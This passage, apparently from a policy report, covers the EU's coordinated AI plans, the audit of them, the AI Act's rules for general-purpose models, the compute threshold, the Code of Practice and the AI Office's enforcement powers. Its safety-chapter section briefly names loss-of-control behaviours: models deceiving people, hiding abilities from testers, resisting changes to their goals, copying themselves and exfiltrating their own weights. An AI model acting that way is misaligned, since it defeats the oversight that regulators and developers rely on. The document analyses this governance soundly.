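| Yearly review of the plan | None; one incomplete internal report in 2022 |
| €20 billion of investment, 2018–2020 | More than €20 billion |
| €1.5 billion of EU research money, 2018–2020 | €1.4 billion |
| Up to €1.5 billion for test sites | €110.8 million for four sites by the time of the audit |

The auditors traced much of the poor coordination to the group of national officials. It had no terms of reference and no broad mandate from senior levels, and the Council did not follow up its work. The group hardly discussed research priorities, although research took the largest share of public money. One result was that the EU paid for three classifications of AI by three teams that did not coordinate. In the United States, by contrast, a permanent committee with defined duties had coordinated the research plans of federal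 agencies since 2018.

It was unclear how much each country was supposed to contribute to the common target. Only nine of the 20 authorities that replied had set multi-year spending targets. The Commission had no documented assessment to justify the €20 billion figure and had not specified how to measure it. Meeting such a target is weak evidence that a policy is working. The EU exceeded the target for 2018 to 2020, but the gap between American and European investment more than doubled over the same years.

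Tracking was the weakest area. AI Watch had a mandate to provide data only for 2019 to 2021, so the Commission had no comparable figures for the next two years, and its reports on national strategies stopped after 2022. ChatGPT appeared during those two years, when the most capable systems changed most. The internal report of 2022 did find that 20 of the 38 actions due in 2021 or 2022 under the revised plan were late.

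Some of the money did not go where it was meant to. The auditors looked at 20 randomly chosen companies that had received capital from a fund for AI and blockchain. Only six showed substantial evidence of innovation in either field, and two no longer existed. About 52% of the fund's money had gone to companies outside the EU.

### The Commission's replies

In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) defended the plans as a framework that had led 23 member states to adopt AI strategies. It said that building an industry takes time and that many of the new facilities had only just opened. It accepted half of the auditors' recommendations, counting each part separately, and agreed that the 2018 target could "no longer serve as a benchmark". It said it would set a new target with help from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and check progress regularly.

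The Commission refused to agree investment targets with each country. It argued that national targets might lead governments to fund the same fashionable research twice and neglect the rest, whereas pooled money could buy supercomputers that no single country would build. It also refused to label AI spending across the whole EU budget or to set AI-specific performance targets. The EU tracks spending in that way only for climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and the Commission did not want to give recipients more paperwork.

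The auditors counted €1.4 billion of EU spending on AI for 2021 and 2022, against a target of €2 billion, while the Commission reported more than €3 billion. The auditors had searched for terms such as "machine learning" in the titles of projects with signed grants, which misses projects that use AI but don't mention it in their titles. The Commission used its own labels for the amounts in calls for proposals and included AI in every part of the research programme, which could count projects where AI is a minor tool. Both methods are defensible, but the Commission's total was more than twice the auditors', which supports the auditors' complaint that the EU lacked an agreed way to measure its own effort.

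In November 2024, national ministers agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024) that the old targets were obsolete, and called for a revision of the 2021 plan. Like the Commission, they disliked prescriptive national targets, and they preferred more effort on commercialising research to more monitoring of grant recipients. The weak coordination therefore came from national governments' reluctance to be held to numerical targets as well as from an oversight by the Commission.

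### What planning could do about long-term risk

A plan of this kind can pay for research that companies neglect. From 2022 to 2025 the EU gave €7.4 million to ELSA, a network of laboratories working on secure and safe AI. That is about half a percent of what the European Court of Auditors counted as AI spending in 2021 and 2022 alone. Much work of this kind concerns the reliability of current systems. Still, the Commission could have given far more money in this way without a new law or anyone's permission to inspect a model.

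It could also have paid for monitoring. AI Watch had staff, a budget and a duty to report, and it counted investments and compared national strategies. A few more analysts could have tracked what the leading models could do, much as Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. They could have tested publicly available models and warned the Commission in 2020 that general-purpose systems were coming. This team would have met the requirement for technical staff, and also the requirement for a mandate if the Commission had asked it to look ahead.

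The Commission had its own reasons not to ask whether the most capable AI systems might become uncontrollable. Its plans were meant to speed up the spread of AI, and the same digital department was responsible for promoting the technology and for much of the thinking about its dangers. An official who reported such a risk would have been arguing against the department's main programme. Such a report would have been easier to write if the work on dangers had been managed separately, or at least had its own budget.

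Stronger coordination was also possible. The auditors note that the EU has a framework for climate policy that aligns national measures with common objectives. The open method did not rule out something similar for AI. Governments could have each agreed to name an office for advanced AI and report to the others every year. They would probably have done so only if they already believed in the risk, since it was hard under the plans to hold them even to investment goals they all shared.

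OpenAI and Google were not parties to the coordinated plans, and the national strategies gave officials no right to see an unreleased model, demand test results or delay a release. The EU needed a law with duties for companies to create those powers, but the draft that the Commission published alongside the 2021 plan still classified AI mainly by its intended use.

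## How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. In December 2023 the EU institutions agreed on a separate set of duties for the companies that make these models, with stricter duties for the most capable ones. The duty to deal with loss of control comes from this addition.

### A law organised by intended use

The draft classified AI systems by their "intended purpose". AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a policy database's copy of the final law, defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, mostly in eight areas that included recruitment, education, policing and border control. It set few or no requirements for other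 systems.

A language model doesn't fit this scheme, because its provider has no particular use in mind. Suppose a software company built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 to decide which emergency patients an ambulance service should reach first. The tool would be high-risk, so the software company would have to check the quality of the training data and document how the system works. But OpenAI chose the data and did not publish them. OpenAI could correct a flaw for all its customers at once, but it would have no duties because it did not market GPT-3 for emergencies.

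Within four months of the proposal, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) warned in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* that it was unclear whether the maker of a model like GPT-3 or the company adapting it had to meet the requirements. They expected the confusion to create loopholes. They also thought the proposal's eight high-risk areas were too rigid, because the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within those areas, and a digital assistant that gives people medical or financial advice did not seem to belong to any of them.

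### The Council's texts of 2021 and 2022

The Council initially proposed exempting general-purpose systems. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency drafted a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Its new Article 52a stated that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Only a company that gave the system a high-risk use would have to comply.

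A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a provider can't manage the risks of uses it doesn't know about, and the company that chooses the use knows most about the patients or job applicants affected. But in the ambulance example, the exemption leaves all the duties with a company that can't see the training data or change the model.

After taking over the presidency, France reversed the exemption in May 2022. Its proposed recital, reproduced in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), called for responsibilities to be shared fairly among the companies that contribute to a product. Providers of general-purpose systems that might be put to a high-risk use would have some duties of their own and would have to help companies building on their systems comply.

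National ministers adopted a softer version on 6 December 2022. Under the Council of the European Union's 2022 text of the same title, some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission set out the details in an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation over which national governments have a strong say. The ministers wanted to keep the final decision. A provider could also avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

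OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The ministers' text came out of 18 months of talks about components, such as speech recognition and translation, that might end up inside a high-risk product. The ministers were not considering a model that could be dangerous whatever product it was in.

### Parliament's position of June 2023

Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT came out, so it had time to react. In April 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, and ten other members signed an open letter calling for rules for very powerful AI. On 14 June Parliament adopted its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

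Article 28b of that version dealt with "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Before releasing such a model, even as open source, the provider would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts, and register the model in an EU database. These duties would apply whatever anyone later built on the model. The model would also need an appropriate level of "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily a system lets people correct it, but the negotiators later dropped that word.

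Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, argued for this approach on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They said that the builders of these systems have the money and knowledge to comply, while most companies that use them are small. They also wanted the duties in the Act itself, because waiting for implementing acts would delay them further. But they thought Parliament had defined its category badly, because a provider might avoid the rules for foundation models by selling only a finished product and refusing to let other companies build on its model. They proposed a single category for all general-purpose systems, with outside assessors checking each one.

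Critics feared that duties OpenAI could easily bear would ruin a start-up. In reply, Brakel and Uuk cited aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. This shows that an industry can grow under strict safety rules, but airlines were an established business by then, so it is weaker evidence about a company with 20 employees and one model.

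Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2023, looked for a compromise that would put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. The Council's October 2023 note on the *Proposal for a Regulation* suggested stricter rules for "very capable" models and for systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. A new AI Office would supervise them and could suspend a model as a last resort. Levies on the companies would help pay for the office's staff, and the office would keep a register of approved outside experts who could attack models to find weaknesses. The final Act includes neither the levies nor the register.

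### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

The compromise nearly failed in November, when France and Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models and a meeting with Parliament's negotiators broke up early. About a week later the two governments and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the Act should regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in its use. Under their proposal, developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what each model can do and where it fails. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce some later if companies broke the codes.

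All three governments wanted Europe to have AI companies of its own. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were the leading candidates, and both opposed the rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral and held shares in it. This is much better evidence of industry pressure than anything in the record of the 2017 robotics resolution. It doesn't prove the companies changed the governments' minds, because a government that wants a national champion may protect it without being asked.

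Parliament's negotiators replied that self-regulation was not enough for models that thousands of products would depend on. The argument for regulating uses rather than models also fails when someone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because no authority supervises that use.

The three governments were more convincing about how little anyone knew. There were no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023, and a law that prescribed particular tests would soon have been out of date. Spain's next draft, described in the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November 2023, avoided this problem by putting general duties in the law and leaving the methods to codes of practice. A company could ignore a code but would still have to fulfil the duties.

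### The deal of December 2023

The institutions reached agreement late on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. They kept the structure of Spain's draft but changed several details that affect how much of the law applies to advanced AI.

The draft would have presumed that a model posed a systemic risk if a company used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. No publicly known model had reached that level, so the strictest rules might have applied to nobody at first. The final threshold is 10²⁵ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that this is low enough to include GPT-4.

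The draft had a separate trigger for models with 10,000 business users in the EU. In the final Act, that number is only one of the criteria the Commission weighs when it decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. An introductory recital still mentions market reach as if it were enough on its own, probably a leftover from the draft. The negotiators also reduced the obligations of smaller companies. The draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk.

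One change moved toward more oversight. The draft required companies to deal with risks from selling or using a model. The final text adds risks from developing it, although lawyers disagree about how far this covers work before release.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Exempt until someone gives it a high-risk use |
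| May 2022 | French draft | Some duties if a high-risk use is possible |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for every foundation model |
| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Codes of conduct, no sanctions at first |
| 28 November 2023 | Spanish draft | Duties for all models, more above 10²⁶ operations or 10,000 business users |
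| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties for all models, more above 10²⁵ operations or by Commission decision |

National governments approved the deal unanimously in February 2024, after France had hesitated for weeks. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. Several members of Parliament were angry because France had presented the fight over the rules as a defence of Europe's independence from American companies.

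### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

"Significant generality" is vague, so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess doesn't count, however much computing power its training used. Companies that adapt someone else's model become providers themselves only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

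Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can acquire systemic-risk status. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* begin with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the training data and the amount of computation.

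A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Recital 112, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies this early deadline on the grounds that companies reserve computing power before they start training. The provider can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

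High-impact capabilities are judged by comparison with the best models, so the category should change as the field advances. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that it may also change as society adapts. Such changes make sense for a model whose misuse people have learned to prevent, but less so for one that could help to make a biological weapon, because that model doesn't become safer when a better one appears.

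### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

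Providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties, which apply to open-source models too. Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
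- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A provider doesn't need a licence or anyone's approval before releasing a model. Between licensing and penalties, the EU chose penalties, but it also imposed continuing duties that let officials see some of the evidence before a disaster.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition therefore excludes near misses.

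### Counting training operations

A common approximation for the computing power used to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four operations per parameter, which makes six in total.

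A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 3.6 times the threshold. These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. With the same training data, a model of 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. The dividing line for that amount of data is about 111 billion parameters.

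The same arithmetic weakens one of the complaints of November 2023. Mistral's only public model at the time had about 7 billion parameters. Training it on even 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in Spain's draft. The strictest rules would therefore not have affected any product Mistral was then selling, though it had reason to care about them because it was planning larger models.

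### Why the measure is losing its value

The number of operations is a proxy for what a model can do. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, describes it as "one of the relevant approximations" and provides for the EU to adjust the threshold and supplement it with tests of capability. The measure is available early, and a company can't lower it by making a model perform badly on a test.

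Better training methods make the threshold of 10²⁵ operations less useful over time. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two thirds every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would need only about 3.7 × 10²³ in December 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 how this could happen. Its V3 model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a Commission spokesperson acknowledged that DeepSeek had reached advanced capabilities with less computing power.

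The formula above covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model, often by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for success. Recital 111 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so a company should add both to its total. But an outsider who knows a model's size and training data can no longer estimate that total, because the company may have used a little or a great deal of computation after pretraining.

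The computation a model uses to answer a question doesn't count toward the threshold. A model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half the threshold. A 500-token answer takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations. If the model first reasons through 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about 100 times as many operations and may be far better on a hard problem in programming or chemistry, but the model's legal status is the same. A company could also run thousands of copies together, or give them tools, without adding any training computation.

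Caputo thinks the threshold matters more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a small regulator a practical way to decide which models to examine. If capability no longer depends mainly on the size of the first training run, more companies could build dangerous models and officials would not know where to look. He also objects to the Act's focus on models, since agents and other systems built from them may be the main source of risk. He wrote when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs. Pretraining has since made rapid progress again, but his concern about the threshold still holds, because computation at the time of use also adds capability.

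The threshold also covers too many models. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it, many of them well behind the leading models. Their providers have to do the full assessment or argue for an exemption, while a more capable model below the threshold avoids these requirements unless the Commission designates it. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Act as amended in July 2026 still had the original number. Raising it would exclude the outdated models, but it would also exclude more of the capable models that were trained efficiently.

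### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice explains how to assess a systemic risk, which Article 55 does not. The explanation is in a chapter on safety and security that applies only to systemic-risk models. Independent experts drafted the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led one of the working groups.

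Companies that sign must always assess four named risks.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
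| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination among the named risks, and civil rights groups objected when the drafters moved it off that list. The same draft listed AI that automates AI research as a separate risk. The final version lists this as one possible source of loss of control, along with deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

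A signatory first writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. The framework divides each named risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and sets the level of risk the company will accept. For loss of control, one tier might be a model that can copy itself to an outside server without help. The company must also estimate when its models will reach higher tiers.

For each model, the company then gathers what is already known about the risk, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers need enough time, computing power and access to bring out the model's full abilities, and they must consider that it may be hiding some of them. Independent outside evaluators must take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified people. The company compares the results with its risk tiers and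 leaves a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or not release it.

The company describes all this in a model report, which it normally has to give the AI Office by the time of release. In the report, the company also explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and it must update the report if that reasoning stops being valid, for example because users have found a way around the safeguards.

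The Code's rules on reporting incidents are more precise than the Act's, which require reports "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, so the Code requires a report on one form of loss of control even if nobody has been hurt.

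The main weakness is that each company chooses its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. The AI Office can criticise the choice, but neither the Act nor the Code contains a number or test result that would settle a dispute. Two companies could find the same ability in their models, reach opposite decisions, and both document their arguments well. The drafters had little choice in 2025, since experts did not agree on where the limits should be. A regulator could reduce these differences by comparing the frameworks and holding every company to the strictest limit that a competitor has shown to be workable.

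### Who signed and who refused

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories.

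Kaplan's complaint has some basis. The Act does not mention risk tiers or safety margins, and it mentions outside testing of models but does not require it, so a company could argue that it can assess its risks without these practices. But Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art, and several of Meta's competitors were already using most of these practices.

xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not what companies disliked most. Much of it resembles policies that the leading laboratories had already written for themselves. That made it easier to sign, and it also means that the Code changed their behaviour less than its length might suggest. What it added was a duty to show the work to a public authority, which since August 2026 has been able to fine a company for failing to comply with the Act.

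### Long-term risk in the law

Loss of control appears by name only in the Code, which is voluntary. The binding definition of systemic risk refers to serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, as published by the European Commission, links the two by mentioning "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital creates no duties, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so a company that ignored loss of control entirely would struggle to convince a judge that it had assessed its systemic risks.

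This is a large change from 2017, when Parliament's committee deleted a warning on the same subject from a non-binding resolution. The Act's category also shifts as the most capable models improve, so it will apply to systems more advanced than those of 2023 without a new law. Companies that sell such models in Europe must now by law look for long-term risk, reduce it and be able to prove that they did.

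The AI Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A company that never offers its model in the EU has no duties under the Act, even if an accident with that model would harm Europeans. The Act also exempts military systems.

Under Article 55, companies can rely on the Code only until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies that follow the standard will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Engineers from industry do much of the work in standards bodies, and Clarke and colleagues warned in 2021 that companies could capture technical specifications under the Act. If a future standard treated loss of control lightly, a company that followed it could still be presumed to comply, and Recital 110 would be the main remaining argument for demanding more.

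## The European AI Office

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It is the closest the EU has come to the agency that Parliament requested in 2017, and since August 2026 it has had much stronger powers than Parliament wanted then. But it is not independent, and its safety unit has only about 40 people.

### From a speech on extinction to an office

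In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement, signed by hundreds of AI developers and academics, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She wanted quick adoption of the AI Act and a global panel of scientists like the IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments, but she did not ask for a new EU body.

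In her speech at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park on 2 November, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), Ursula von der Leyen named four things that governments would need to manage the risks of very complex AI: independent scientists with the means to evaluate it, international testing standards, routine reporting of significant incidents, and alerts from trusted outsiders. She said a European AI Office could oversee the most advanced models along these lines and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She also wanted public authorities to be able to intervene if self-regulation failed. Later that month, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct without sanctions for the same models, which could easily have left the Office with no rules to enforce.

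Much of her list is now in EU law. Her model for incident reporting was aviation, which publishes its errors so that everyone can learn from them. Under EU law, AI companies report serious incidents to the Office, but neither the companies nor the Office has to publish the reports.

The Commission founded the Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political deal on the AI Act and before the Act became law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Office develops ways to evaluate general-purpose models, monitors them for unforeseen risks, investigates possible infringements and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI in Europe. The Office began work in its new structure on 16 June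 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

### Inside the Commission or outside it

In its June 2023 version of the AI Act, Parliament had wanted the AI Office to be an EU body independent of the Commission, with its own legal personality, although it would mostly have advised and coordinated national authorities. *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog's summary of a Euractiv report, says that negotiators reduced this to a body within the Commission with a separate budget line. How much autonomy the Office should have was still a sensitive question among officials.

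The founding decision gave the AI Office very little independence. The Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, and follows that department's annual management plan. A footnote specifies that it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, unlike the EU's anti-fraud office. The AI Act treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff can therefore investigate a company, but the Commission, which is led by politicians, legally decides any fine.

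There were good reasons in 2024 to make the AI Office a Commission department rather than an agency. The Commission could create a department by itself, whereas an agency needs a law. The Commission proposed the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, and it started work four years later, in July 2025. On the same schedule, an AI agency proposed in 2024 would have opened in 2028.

There was also a legal obstacle. Since a 1958 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the institutions can give to bodies that the treaties don't mention, and deciding how much risk from a model is acceptable takes a lot of discretion. But in 2014 the Court let the EU's financial markets agency keep a power to ban short selling in emergencies, because the law set strict conditions for using it.

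The Commission is also a single enforcer with experience dealing with very large companies. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this arrangement with data protection, where 27 national authorities share the work and some have faced criticism for limited resources and inconsistent decisions. Those authorities are independent, so independence alone doesn't produce strong enforcement.

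The first argument against the arrangement is that one department both promotes AI and polices it. The same conflict made it awkward for officials to study long-term risk under the coordinated plans. *The European AI Office*, from data.europa.eu, lists the Office's six units, including one for safety and one for regulation and compliance. The other four deal mainly with research, innovation and the use of AI in fields such as health.

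Political pressure is the more serious problem. Most of the companies the Office supervises are American, and ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that recent EU antitrust fines on US technology companies have irked President Trump. Uuk summarises a *New York Times* investigation of September 2026, which found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs. Commissioners have to weigh those costs, but an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous shouldn't have to. If the same institution weighs the costs and assesses the models, outsiders can't tell whether it dropped a case for lack of evidence or to avoid a trade dispute.

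Putting the Office inside the Commission was probably the right choice in 2024, when the alternative was having nobody ready to enforce the Act, but it is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. The Commission could remove much of the doubt, without creating an agency, by letting the safety unit publish its technical findings before the commissioners decide how to respond.

### From a request for documents to a ban

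Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Act arranges the Commission's powers roughly in order of severity.

Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and information, such as a model's technical documentation, the summary of its training data, or its model report under the Code of Practice. Its staff may already have a lead from one of the separate channels that Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes for complaints from citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and for companies that build on someone else's model. ABC News reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff.

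Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or to judge whether a company complies when the documents are not enough. Its own staff or independent experts can run the tests. They can request access through an API (the interface that lets other programs send queries to a model) or by other technical means, including the source code. METR had no legal right to request such access when it assessed Anthropic.

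If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

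The harshest of these measures all concern a model's availability on the European market. An order to withdraw a model from sale in Europe would not stop a company in California from using the same model for its own research.

Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million. The same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access, so a provider cannot limit itself to a smaller fine by hiding a breach. Christoph gives a lower maximum for such obstruction, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that limit comes from Article 99, which concerns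 AI systems.

The Office prefers to talk with companies before using any of these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, with formal powers for when dialogue is not sufficient. The Office had held such talks for a year before August 2026. They are quicker than an investigation, and engineers may speak more freely in them than in a legal proceeding. But they leave little public record. Christoph also warns that companies will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation if the talks end in vague assurances.

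Companies that signed the Code of Practice can expect more trust. Under the Commission's guidelines, those that did not sign, such as Meta, should expect more requests and will have to give more detail.

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they changed how seriously platforms took the law. A similar pace would be less reassuring for advanced AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a weekend, while a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides against it. Officials can skip this step in urgent cases.

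Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. This extra time matters less as companies replace those models with newer ones.

### The Board, the Forum and the Scientific Panel

Three bodies advise the Commission on the AI Act, and none of them can give orders to a company.

Each member state has one representative on the AI Board. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code of practice is adequate. Uuk reports that Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, chaired the Board's tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. The Board approved new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. This should give it more continuity than a presidency that rotates every six months.

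The Advisory Forum represents outside interests. At its meeting on 16 November, it elected two co-chairs. One, from a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents commercial views, and the other, from a digital rights organisation, represents non-commercial views.

The Scientific Panel matters most for long-term risk. It has 60 independent experts and first met in the summer of 2026. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career on long-term risks and was the first executive director of the Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. By contrast, in 2019 the Commission's expert group moved its examples of longer-term concerns to a footnote.

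The panel's main instrument is the qualified alert, which its members can send to the Office if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The Commission could then give that status to a very capable model that falls below the training-compute threshold. An alert can also lead to an evaluation or a request for documents.

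The Office doesn't have to act on an alert. In November 2024, the Commission's draft procedures for the panel required a qualified majority of the members to issue one. The Future of Life Institute argued in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that this bar was unnecessarily high, partly because an alert triggers nothing automatically, and proposed a simple majority. On a panel of 60, a simple majority is 31 votes, while a two-thirds majority would be 40. The institute also wanted the Office to publish a summary of its decision on every alert.

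The institute was right on both points. A false alarm takes up some of the Office's staff time, but a missed warning about a dangerous model could do far more harm, so alerts should be easy to issue. If the Office had to explain publicly why it set an alert aside, the panel would provide some of the independence that the Office lacks. The panel cannot provide much more, because its members have other jobs and it relies on the Office for administrative support.

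### What the Digital Omnibus added and postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to make compliance easier for companies. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the Office more to supervise and postponed another part of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

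The Office already supervised models. It now also has exclusive responsibility for products built on them if the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the product, or if the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, because OpenAI makes its model and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. If a French start-up builds a legal assistant on OpenAI's model, the French authorities supervise the assistant and the Office supervises the model.

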